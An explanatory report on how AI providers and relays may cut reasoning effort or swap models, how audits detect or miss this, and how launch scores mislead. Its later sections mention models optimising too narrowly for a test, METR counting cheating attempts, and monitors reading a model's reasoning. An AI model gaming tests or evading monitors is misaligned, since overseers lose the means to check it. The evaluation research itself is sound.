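A tester can make a downgrade harder to hide by using the next level down as the control, such as medium when paying for high. That comparison would expose a relay that replaces high with medium, but it takes more pairs because the gap between neighbouring levels is smaller. A relay that downgrades only some requests would still be hard to detect.

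A relay could also detect the test, since it reads every request and few customers send the same Nim position twice in a row at two effort levels. It could deliver the paid effort on those requests and cut reasoning on everything else. SWAP generates new numbers for each problem, which stops a relay from reusing stored answers but doesn't disguise the type of problem. A better test would hide its questions among the customer's normal work and leave more time between the two requests, though the state of the service could change in that time.

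Even a relay that swaps the model can pass the test. The test uses problems of the same type and difficulty for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and both models do better on them at high effort. If a relay sells Sol but sends every request to Luna at the effort the customer chose, the high-effort answers will still beat the low-effort ones. The relay should pass after about 13 pairs, at roughly a twelfth of the cost per pair.

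### Tests for swapped models

A customer therefore also needs to check which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is difficult because an outsider can usually see only the questions and answers. Most tests compare a relay's answers with trusted answers from the real model, but SWAP compares the relay with itself.

For each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, Wu, Zhao and colleagues chose 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often didn't. They asked each question five times on 20 relays and flagged differences in accuracy on seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost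 a flag. The team didn't run a matching retest of the official service, so nobody knows how many would have done so without any change at the relay.

The researchers requested low effort throughout, so their results are little use for finding out whether a relay delivers high effort. They also couldn't rule out that a flagged relay used the right model with a different effort setting. Their test can also miss a closely related model that answers only some of the requests. In simulations, it raised a flag only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of the requests meant for Astra, but every time when Luna answered all of them.

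IRIS asks a model for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at randomness follow a distinctive pattern. It doesn't need questions with right answers, and it can estimate what share of requests went to a substitute model. For pairs of models that are easy enough to tell apart, it detected a substitute answering 30% of requests in 85% of cases on average. But it also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of companies that were serving the same model, because the companies ran it at different precision or with different software. A flag shows that two services differ, and the customer still has to find out whether the difference matters.

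Other tests need a copy of the model for comparison. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires full access to a reference model, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) score a service's answers on their own hardware. After a few hundred requests, costing cents in total, their test detects a substitute model that handles 10% of requests. It kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest services tried. The test is much better than SWAP at finding occasional cheating, but it is designed to detect a different model rather than reduced reasoning by the right one.

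A careful relay customer would run both a test for swapped models and SWAP, which tests for reduced effort, because each can miss the problem the other is meant to detect.

### Why SWAP can't settle the question about developers

SWAP also works on a developer's own API. The passes on the honest channel are modest evidence that high effort did more than low effort (or no reasoning) for 20 models from eight developers in autumn 2026. They don't show that high effort did as much as it had when each model came out.

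If a developer cut the reasoning at high effort by half, high effort would usually still beat low effort, so the API would pass a test that compares the two. If the developer cut both levels, the gap between them might not shrink at all. OpenAI did something similar in ChatGPT in January 2026, when it lowered Light, Standard and Extended thinking together. A subscriber who compared Extended with Light that month would probably still have gotten better answers from Extended.

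SWAP can't detect a lower default either, because the tester sets the effort on every request. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, users could still choose high.

SWAP also can't detect a cut that doesn't change the answers. Moon compared Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort and at its default, which is also high. Accuracy barely differed, so SWAP would have found mostly ties, but calls that specified high effort cost about one cent more each (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). The two settings may not have been equivalent, or a few unusually long answers may have raised the average.

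For this purpose, the score at the paid high-effort setting is more useful than the test's pass-or-fail verdict. A customer who runs the same number of pairs on a developer's API every month, at a difficulty where high effort sometimes fails, could notice a drop in the high-effort score even if the API kept passing. This again requires a baseline and the sample sizes needed for any before-and-after test.

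## How could reasoning use be made verifiable?

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a reply from OpenAI's o4-mini to a question about a ship's speed. OpenAI billed for 2,950 output tokens, but the customer could read only 326. The other 2,624 were hidden reasoning, so the customer had to trust OpenAI's count. SWAP, the test by Zhang and colleagues, can show that high effort does more than low effort, but not how many tokens either used.

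Researchers have proposed several ways to check the number of reasoning tokens. Most are designed to detect overcharging for tokens, rather than hidden limits on how many the model produces.

### What buyers can't judge

Reasoning would remain a credence good even with an accurate token count, because customers would know how much they received but not whether they needed it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. A customer who always paid for the highest level would see correct answers but not learn that the lowest would have been enough.

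Customers who can check an answer can start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the answer fails. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest effort, although some of the gain probably comes from having two attempts. But few people have a quick way to check a legal summary or a tax calculation. The study therefore recommends that providers make reasoning charges verifiable and specify what each effort level controls, including its token budget.

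### What providers gain by choosing the amount

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show how billing by the token can reward reasoning that isn't worth its cost. In their example, two providers add 25% to their costs, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the customer. The figures below follow from those assumptions:

| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Customer's gain after paying | Provider's profit |
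|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, little reasoning | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 |
| A, much reasoning | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| B, little reasoning | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 |
| B, much reasoning | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

Customers prefer A to B whichever mode A uses, so A chooses more reasoning and quadruples its profit. The extra reasoning costs A 75 cents and is worth only 40 cents to the customer.

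In simulated markets based on the measured accuracy of real models, the best choices of compute would have produced up to 19% more combined benefit for customers and providers. In one test with reasoning models, the gap was only about 0.6%. These results depend on the dollar values the researchers assigned to accuracy.

On a flat-rate subscription, the same freedom gives a provider an incentive to shorten reasoning. The model also assumes that customers know each provider's average accuracy and price, which limits how much a provider can change the amount of reasoning before they leave. If the provider makes the change secretly, that limit has no effect until customers notice.

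The researchers propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected accuracy. Provider A would win with little reasoning and receive 90 cents. The combined benefit would rise, but A would get all of the increase, and the customer's gain would fall from 55 cents to 50. Because payment depends on accuracy, nobody needs to count hidden tokens, but someone has to grade the answers.

### Estimating the count from the answer

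Wang and colleagues' tool, PALACE, estimates how much reasoning an answer should have taken. The provider releases sample questions with the full reasoning and answers. A small language model learns from these samples to predict the length of the reasoning using only the question and answer. It has separate versions for subjects such as mathematics and medicine. The auditor then compares the predicted length with the length billed.

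The versions built on Qwen models came within 33% of the true count for about 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. An accurate bill for a single mathematics problem would therefore often look wrong. The errors partly cancel over many questions, and the total for mathematics was off by only about 7%.

A dishonest provider can manipulate the estimate because it supplies both the answers and the training examples. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers to be longer without any extra reasoning, which raised PALACE's estimates by 30% on average. They also planted altered examples in the training data, which made PALACE more than triple its estimate whenever an answer began with "Think harder".

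### Committing to hidden tokens

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the provider to commit to its hidden tokens before it knows which ones an auditor will check. For each token, the provider computes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the token and of the surrounding block of text. It turns these into a hash, a short code that changes if the input changes. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains, and gives that hash to the auditor.

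The auditor later picks some tokens at random, and the provider must supply their embeddings and the other hashes needed to recompute the final code. If the codes match, the provider has not altered those tokens since it made the commitment. Nonsense tokens would also pass this check, so CoIn also uses small neural networks to estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

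CoIn caught 94.7% of cases on average when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. It also makes mistakes about honest providers. The network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of genuine samples. A provider that fails an audit may have to show the customer the original reasoning. Otherwise, the audit reveals fewer than 4% of the tokens and less than 40% of the block embeddings. Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct the text from these and recovered its general meaning but not its wording.

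Hoque and colleagues defeated CoIn by repeating the genuine reasoning, which inflated the token count by 1,469% on average. A rule against identical blocks would stop exact copies, but adding a few tokens to each copy gave it a new hash and still inflated the count by 687% on average. The commitment proves that the provider chose the text before the audit, but not that the model wrote it while answering the question.

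### Detecting padded answers

Providers can also inflate the charge for text that customers can see. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can report more tokens than the model used for the same visible text. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this over-reporting produced 1.3 to 1.5 times the true count. Making the model write more, for example with a hidden instruction to elaborate, increased the length at least tenfold.

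An audit published in September 2026 sends a service 20 questions twice, the second time with a request for a longer answer. An honest service's second answer should be much longer, but the request adds little if the provider has already lengthened the answers. A question scores one point if the second answer is at most 60% longer than the first, and two if it is no longer at all. The audit flags a service if its three highest scores add up to at least three.

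On four open-weight models, the audit detected padding 85.1% of the time, averaged across tests with different shares of padded answers. The false alarm rate averaged under 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model when its system prompt simply described it as a helpful assistant.

Chen and colleagues then flagged 7 of 15 third-party services selling GPT models, but they do not treat this as proof of cheating. Newer models may respond less to requests for length, which could also explain the flags. None of the four services advertising the older GPT-4o mini was flagged, compared with 7 of the 11 advertising newer models, a split that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. There is no result from OpenAI's own API for comparison.

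### Which audits would expose too little reasoning?

Suppose a provider cuts the reasoning on a typical question from 12,000 tokens to 4,000. If it reports 4,000, the bill is accurate, and a customer who has kept earlier bills can see the drop without an audit. If it still reports 12,000, it is overcharging, and an audit for inflated counts might catch it.

| What the provider does | PALACE | CoIn | Chen and colleagues' audit |
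|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts reasoning and reports 4,000 | Could flag a low count if it learned from examples made before the cut | Passes, because the count is right | Does not test hidden reasoning |
| Cuts reasoning but reports 12,000 | Probably passes if it learned from older examples | May detect 8,000 fake tokens, but misses copied blocks | Does not test hidden reasoning |
| Cuts reasoning in an app that shows no count | Has nothing to compare | Could establish a count only if the provider took part | Does not test hidden reasoning |

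PALACE's estimates depend on when its training examples were made. If it was trained on examples from before the cut, it would estimate about 12,000 tokens, and the false report would pass. If it was trained on examples from after the cut, it would estimate about 4,000 and probably flag the false report, but an honest report of 4,000 would then pass as normal. An auditor looking for hidden limits should therefore keep the old version and compare its estimates with those of the new one.

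None of the three is much use against a cut in ChatGPT, where subscribers see no count and pay a flat fee.

### Evidence the provider doesn't control

Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit needs evidence that the provider doesn't control. One option is to count tokens inside a part of the processor that the operator can't tamper with. This works for visible text, but a provider could feed invented reasoning into the counter, so the count has to be tied to the computation that produced the answer.

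*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to verify reasoning use by auditing a small sample of requests. The provider publishes a hash of its model and keeps a compact record of how the model chose each token. An auditor sends questions that look like any other customer's, then identifies itself and demands proof that the model on record produced the answers. Keeping the records slowed the servers by 1% or less. Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so an answer generated in one minute would take roughly 7 to 15 hours to prove. But about 3,000 audits a day should almost certainly be enough to catch a provider within a month if it cheats on a tenth of its requests.

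Guo and colleagues tested swapped models and lower numerical precision, but covered inflated token counts only with a mathematical argument. They did not test reduced effort. If a line in the system prompt sets the effort level, the right model will produce a valid proof even when the level is "low", so the audit would also have to verify the prompt.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, a system that comes closer to this. The customer signs an authorisation for the work. The agent software, the relay and the provider then sign a record each time they pass on a request, and the provider registers hashes of its model and serving rules. An auditor can check that each charge belongs to one genuine request and that the token count, including reasoning tokens, matches the registered setup. If the registration included the default effort and the system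 prompt, a provider couldn't change either without leaving a dated record.

TokenProv adds 54 to 66 milliseconds per request when the provider only signs receipts. A signature proves who reported the usage but doesn't prove that the figure is correct. To verify the figure, the auditor also needs protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, which the provider can prepare later on request. TokenProv and IMMACULATE are research prototypes.

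### What providers could disclose now

Providers could adopt simpler measures much sooner, and already offer some of them:

| Measure | Who offers it in late 2026 | What it would prove | Cost in secrecy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-token count with every answer | OpenAI and Google in their APIs; Anthropic includes hidden reasoning in the billed total | How much the model reasoned, if the count is honest | Almost no delay; rivals learn how efficient the model is |
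| Dated log of default changes | OpenAI and Anthropic, with gaps | When the provider says it changed a setting | No delay; reveals product decisions and perhaps experiments |
| Fixed model versions | OpenAI for most API models, but not for ChatGPT or Codex | That later tests use the same model, if the provider keeps its promise | Old versions take up hardware, and improvements arrive later |
| Outside auditors with server records | Research prototypes only, for token counts | The count and the effort setting, if the records are genuine | Auditors see confidential data; delays range from milliseconds for receipts to hours for proofs |

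OpenAI logged the January 2026 cut to ChatGPT's thinking time, but the entry appeared 25 days late and did not give the size of the cut. A fixed version name would not have helped either, because the model was still GPT-5.2 Thinking. A version number would reflect a change like this only if it covered the whole product, including the default effort, system prompt, token cap and routing rules.

A token count next to each answer would have revealed the cut without any announcement. Suppose that reasoning lengths on a fixed set of questions have a standard deviation of half their average. With 20 answers before a change and 20 after it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 16% of the original average, so a subscriber could detect a halving of reasoning even if all 40 answers were correct. Detecting a smaller cut would take more answers, but subscribers could pool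 their counts. To hide the cut, a provider would have to report false numbers, which is much more serious than leaving a change out of the release notes.

Counts should cover the whole task as well as each step, since a model can spread the same reasoning over more steps. The provider should also show the effort level it actually used, because a low count could also mean that the question was easy.

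Outside auditors would be most useful in disputes over past sessions, such as Ben Vanik's. With Vanik's permission, an auditor could compare Anthropic's records of effort levels and token counts with the settings Vanik reports using, and would not need to read the hidden reasoning.

Promising a minimum number of reasoning tokens would be a mistake, even though it would be easy to check. A provider could train its model to pad its reasoning until it reached the minimum, and the model would actually generate every token billed. Hoque and colleagues exclude this kind of waste from their study because the bill would be accurate. Customers would need accuracy tests to find out whether the extra reasoning improved the answers.

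## Why do limits matter when comparing models released at different times?

People usually measure progress in AI by comparing a new model with an older one. If the older model now reasons less than it did at release, the comparison makes the new one look like a bigger advance than it is. Launch scores can also mislead if the developer got them with more reasoning than customers receive. A score applies only to the model as it was tested, with a particular amount of reasoning and a particular harness, on a particular date.

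### A worked example

Take an invented test on which accuracy rises 6 points with each doubling of reasoning tokens. An older model scored 60% at launch, using 16,000 tokens per question. Its provider now limits it to 4,000 tokens, which is two halvings, so it scores 48%. A new model scores 66% with 16,000 tokens. Someone who tests both today finds a gap of 18 points:

66 − 48 = (66 − 60) + (60 − 48) = 6 + 12

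Of those 18 points, 6 come from the new model being better and 12 from the limit on the old one. Each doubling of tokens is worth 6 points, so the new model needs half as many tokens as the old one to get the same score. A tester who didn't know about the limit would count the 18 points as three doublings and conclude that the new model needs only an eighth as many.

The 18-point gap is still the right figure for a subscriber choosing between the two products today, but it doesn't accurately measure how much the models have improved.

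Relying on the launch score can cause the opposite error. Suppose the developer announces a score of 66% for the new model but gives it only 4,000 tokens in the app, where it scores 54%. A subscriber who still gets 16,000 tokens from the older model would expect to gain 6 points by switching, but would lose 6. A year later, someone who compares the next model with the published 66% will underestimate the product's improvement by 12 points.

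The example assumes that both models gain equally from extra reasoning. If the new model gained only 4 points per doubling, it would lead by 10 points at 4,000 tokens, 6 at 16,000 and 2 at 64,000, and the older model would catch up at 128,000. The size of the new model's lead would then depend on the number of tokens at which the two were compared.

### OpenAI's o3, previewed and released

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on puzzles that people find easy, measured both versions on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. It published the preview scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the later ones in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

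| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | High compute | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |

The preview's high setting used 172 times as much compute as its low setting and scored 12 points more, or about 1.6 points per doubling. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder version of the benchmark, reports costs of roughly $200 per task for the low setting and $20,000 for the high one, prices few customers would have paid to solve a puzzle.

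OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 offered less test-time compute than the preview had used. Less compute may not explain the whole 23-point gap between the preview's low setting and the released model at medium. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and taught to handle images. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on it.

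The released model's two scores show the effect of effort more clearly, because only the effort setting changed. The model scored 12 points higher at medium effort than at low, even though at medium it returned no answer on seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.

At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first, and with about 30 correct answers and 63 tasks unanswered, the full score could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The 82% therefore doesn't show that high effort had nearly restored the preview's performance. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

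Mathematics scores fell too. OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The released model solved about 10% when Epoch tested it in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

The test had changed in the meantime. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch comparing a version with 180 problems to a later one with 290. If the later version includes the original 180, the added problems can't explain the whole drop. Solving 25% of 180 problems means 45 correct answers, which is 15.5% of 290 even if o3 had failed all 110 new problems. The rest of the drop probably comes from the different model, less compute or a different harness. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version more for speed and real-world use.

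OpenAI confirmed the differences when it released o3, so this was not a hidden limit. The December scores can still mislead anyone who sees them in an old chart. A later model that scored 85% on ARC-AGI-1 would seem slightly worse than o3, even though it scored far higher than the released o3.

### Deep Think at the Olympiad and in the app

In 2025, a version of Google's Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google gave that model to a small group of mathematicians. The version it began selling that August was a faster "variation". According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the gold-medal model takes hours to reason about complex problems, and the faster one reached only bronze level on the same Olympiad in Google's own tests.

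Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, reports that the released version scored 61% on the Olympiad, compared with 83% for the gold-medal models. Epoch does not consider the 61% very informative, because the Olympiad has only six problems, and that year five were easy to medium by Olympiad standards and one was extremely hard. As with o3, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap comes from shorter reasoning and how much from other changes to the model. Google was open about the difference, but both versions are called Deep Think, so people may credit the released version with the gold medal.

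Epoch tested the version of Deep Think that people could buy. No API was available, so Epoch's staff entered the FrontierMath problems into the Gemini app by hand. Deep Think set records of 29% on the three easier tiers and 10% on Tier 4, the hardest. Because the app could search the web and run code, these scores don't measure reasoning alone.

Some gaps are too large for such details to matter. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Epoch AI had revised the benchmark in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones. Deep Think had solved five Tier 4 problems. Even if it had also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 17 out of the current 41 private problems, or 41%. Changes to the benchmark therefore explain less than half of Astra's lead, though Astra may also have used more compute.

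### What launch tables compare

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." OpenAI says it ran the GPT tests in its research environment or through the API, and that production ChatGPT may give slightly different answers. The scores in the GPT-5.6 Sol column are not for the version in ChatGPT's Chat mode.

Taking the maximum also inflates scores slightly, because the best of several noisy results tends to be high partly by chance. If four effort levels are really equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. This inflation tends to be larger for models with more effort levels. OpenAI does not explain whether the "maximum" in the table's safety rows, where lower is better, means the best result or the worst.

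OpenAI changed some scores after publishing them, as Forlini (2026) showed in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* by comparing archived copies of the page. On a test of attacks using recent software flaws, OpenAI first reported a score of 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then changed it to 11.5%. It told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level customers could not buy and that it might restore the lower score, which it has since done. Astra scores 39.0% on this test, which is 7.1 or 3.4 times Sol's score, depending on how much reasoning Sol is allowed.

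The 5.5% is the right baseline for customers, who can't buy the higher level. The 11.5% is better for judging how much the technology has improved, provided that Astra's score also reflects its highest level, whether or not customers can buy it.

Scores in such tables fluctuate when the test is small, even without a change in effort. Forlini found that the Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41 problems.

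The harness had a larger effect than any of these changes. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, Astra scored 63% in the standard harness and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the other keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. If that score came from the standard harness, the difference in harness accounts for more than half of the 70-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra's higher score. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to redo work, as Claude Code users found in spring 2026.

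### How evaluators set effort in 2026

Independent evaluators avoid some of these problems by running the tests themselves. ARC Prize warns that self-reported scores vary in prompting and other methods, which rules out a like-for-like comparison. METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, as METR (2026) describes. Evaluators' practices differ:

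| Evaluator | What it tests | How it reports effort | Limit on each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Public APIs | Separate scores, often for several levels | $10,000 per run |
| Artificial Analysis | APIs | In the model's label, such as "GPT-6 Astra (Max)" | The most output the developer allows |
| Epoch AI | APIs; the Gemini app for Deep Think | In the model's label, such as "GPT-5 (high)" | 1,000,000 tokens per FrontierMath problem |
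| METR | API access from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given in its June 2026 post | Not given in that post |

ARC Prize is the most explicit about effort. It publishes its settings, and when it omits a reasoning level, it explains why. But it runs each test only once. On 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a small difference between neighbouring effort levels may be noise.

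Epoch AI labels its scores with the reasoning setting used, which helps readers notice when models were tested at different settings. It gives Claude Opus 4.5 an overall capability score of 149.6 with a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens, and Opus 4.6 a score of 155.6 at max effort. Part of that 6-point rise may come from extra reasoning rather than a better model. On FrontierMath, Epoch forces a model to answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, a cap high enough that most limits on reasoning will come from the model or its provider.

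Labeling a score with its effort level is less useful if readers don't know which level they get themselves. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra at max effort 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It lists the model's default effort as medium, so, as with gpt-oss, the headline score is for more effort than the default. At max effort, each task took 19.2 minutes and cost $6.24 on average.

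The date of a score matters too. OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the same index. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, which uses different tests, and this presumably explains the drop to 57. Putting both scores on one chart would make Astra appear to have got worse.

Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's score on one component of the index, its office-work benchmark AA-Briefcase, when it adds the model. This keeps the index stable, but that part of the score would not change if a provider later cut the model's reasoning. The benchmark's graders are commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a cut in their reasoning could change the grades of newly added models. Artificial Analysis always gives the same rubric check to the same grader, but that doesn't help if the grader itself changes.

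METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. How METR counts attempts to cheat probably affects this estimate more than the model's reasoning effort does. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider either figure robust. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about how to get the model's best performance. An outside evaluator that knows a model's settings only from the developer may have trouble noticing that the model could have reasoned longer.

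Apart from special cases such as Deep Think, the major benchmarks test models through the API, so they don't measure what people get in an app. Testing through the API is sensible because it lets evaluators keep the effort level fixed and repeat thousands of questions.

### Apps that nobody can retest

Giving two ChatGPT models the same thinking time, or choosing the same menu level for both, does not make a comparison between them fair. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models", because the company tunes each model independently.

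An older model and a newer one may be available together only briefly. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT on 5 March 2026 and removed all the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March, which left six days to test them side by side. Reopening an old GPT-5.1 conversation doesn't bring back the old model, since OpenAI automatically continues the conversation with a newer one.

OpenAI usually keeps a model in the API for longer than in ChatGPT. When it announced o3's retirement from ChatGPT for 26 August 2026, it left the API unchanged. A tester can therefore still measure o3 through the API, but not the ChatGPT product that people used, which had its own system prompt, tools and thinking time. Once a model is gone from an app, old results are the only evidence of how it performed there, and they are of limited use unless someone recorded the date, the setting and how long each answer took.

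### Which remedies work?

Publishing a curve of each model's scores at several amounts of compute would be the most useful change. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already plots a model's scores at different reasoning levels against cost per task and joins the points. In the worked example, two such curves would show the 6-point gap at any equal amount of reasoning. They would also show whether one model gains more from extra reasoning than the other.

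A curve can also show where extra effort stops being worthwhile. In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach compared 22 configurations on Artificial Analysis's index and found that the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol bends at high effort, which a comparison at max effort alone would not show.

The horizontal axis can show tokens or cost, and neither is an obvious choice. The same number of tokens does not represent the same amount of work in different models. Cost is more practical for buyers, but a price cut moves the whole curve even when the model hasn't changed. Evaluators should publish both, along with the raw answers. Even then, the curve won't help subscribers unless they can find out where their app falls on it.

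Testing both models again on the same day removes differences in the benchmark and harness, but not the effect of a limit. In the worked example, a same-day test produced the misleading 18-point gap. To separate the effect of a limit from a real difference between the models, the tester also needs the older model's launch score and token count. In the example, the older model's score fell from 60% to 48% as its token count fell from 16,000 to 4,000, so 12 points should be subtracted from the gap. Setting the effort level explicitly avoids a lowered default, but it doesn't help if the provider has reduced how much reasoning each level allows.

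If a developer keeps an old model version available and unchanged, a tester can repeat last year's test on it through the API and attribute any difference in results to the harness, the questions or chance. OpenAI's own comparisons don't always use the original version. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the values published at launch.

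Running an unchanged open-weight model as a control can reveal changes in the test itself. If its score falls from 50% to 44% when a benchmark is revised, the new questions are harder, at least for that model. Adjusting other models' scores by the same six points may not be right for a much stronger model, which could do as well on the new questions as on the old ones.

For most benchmarks, the practical solution is to test each model at several effort levels at launch, save the answers and token counts, and every few months rerun a few dozen problems whose results depend on the effort level.

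### Safety tests at a different effort from the product

Developers also use test scores to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of hacking ability. The new model in the worked example scores 54% with the app's 4,000 tokens, so it wouldn't need them. But the same model scores 66% with the 16,000 tokens a customer can buy through the API.

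Tests of dangerous ability should therefore use at least as much reasoning as any user could get. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6 Sol. To rule out its highest category of cyber risk, it ran the model with large amounts of test-time compute against widely used, well-protected software. It also reports results as curves across effort levels instead of single scores. For one hacking test, it plots success against output tokens, with time limits of two and six hours.

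The 11.5% that OpenAI removed from its launch table is more relevant here than the 5.5% it restored, because a reasoning level that isn't on sale may still be available to the developer's staff or to anyone who steals the model. The developer could also start selling it later.

If a developer tests a model at high reasoning effort and then limits reasoning in the product, its estimate of the product's dangerous abilities errs on the side of caution. But providers can quickly remove limits, and they sometimes add higher reasoning levels after launch, as OpenAI did in Codex. A safety test covers a new level only if the developer tested with that much reasoning.

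Tests of behaviour are different, because models don't always behave worst at the highest effort. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow its safety policies, so a model that passes at high effort might make more mistakes at low effort. But on a task about training other models, OpenAI found that at higher effort its models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the test. Developers should test behaviour at the lowest and highest settings and at the default, which most people use, and repeat the tests when they change the default.

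A limit may also make a model harder to supervise. UK AISI found that monitoring programs caught GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted actions more reliably when they could read its reasoning than when they saw only its actions. A model that skips its reasoning leaves them less to read. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps, though that change came from a new model rather than a limit. A model that reasons less may also be worse at planning something harmful. Finding out which effect is larger would require running the same monitoring test at several effort levels.
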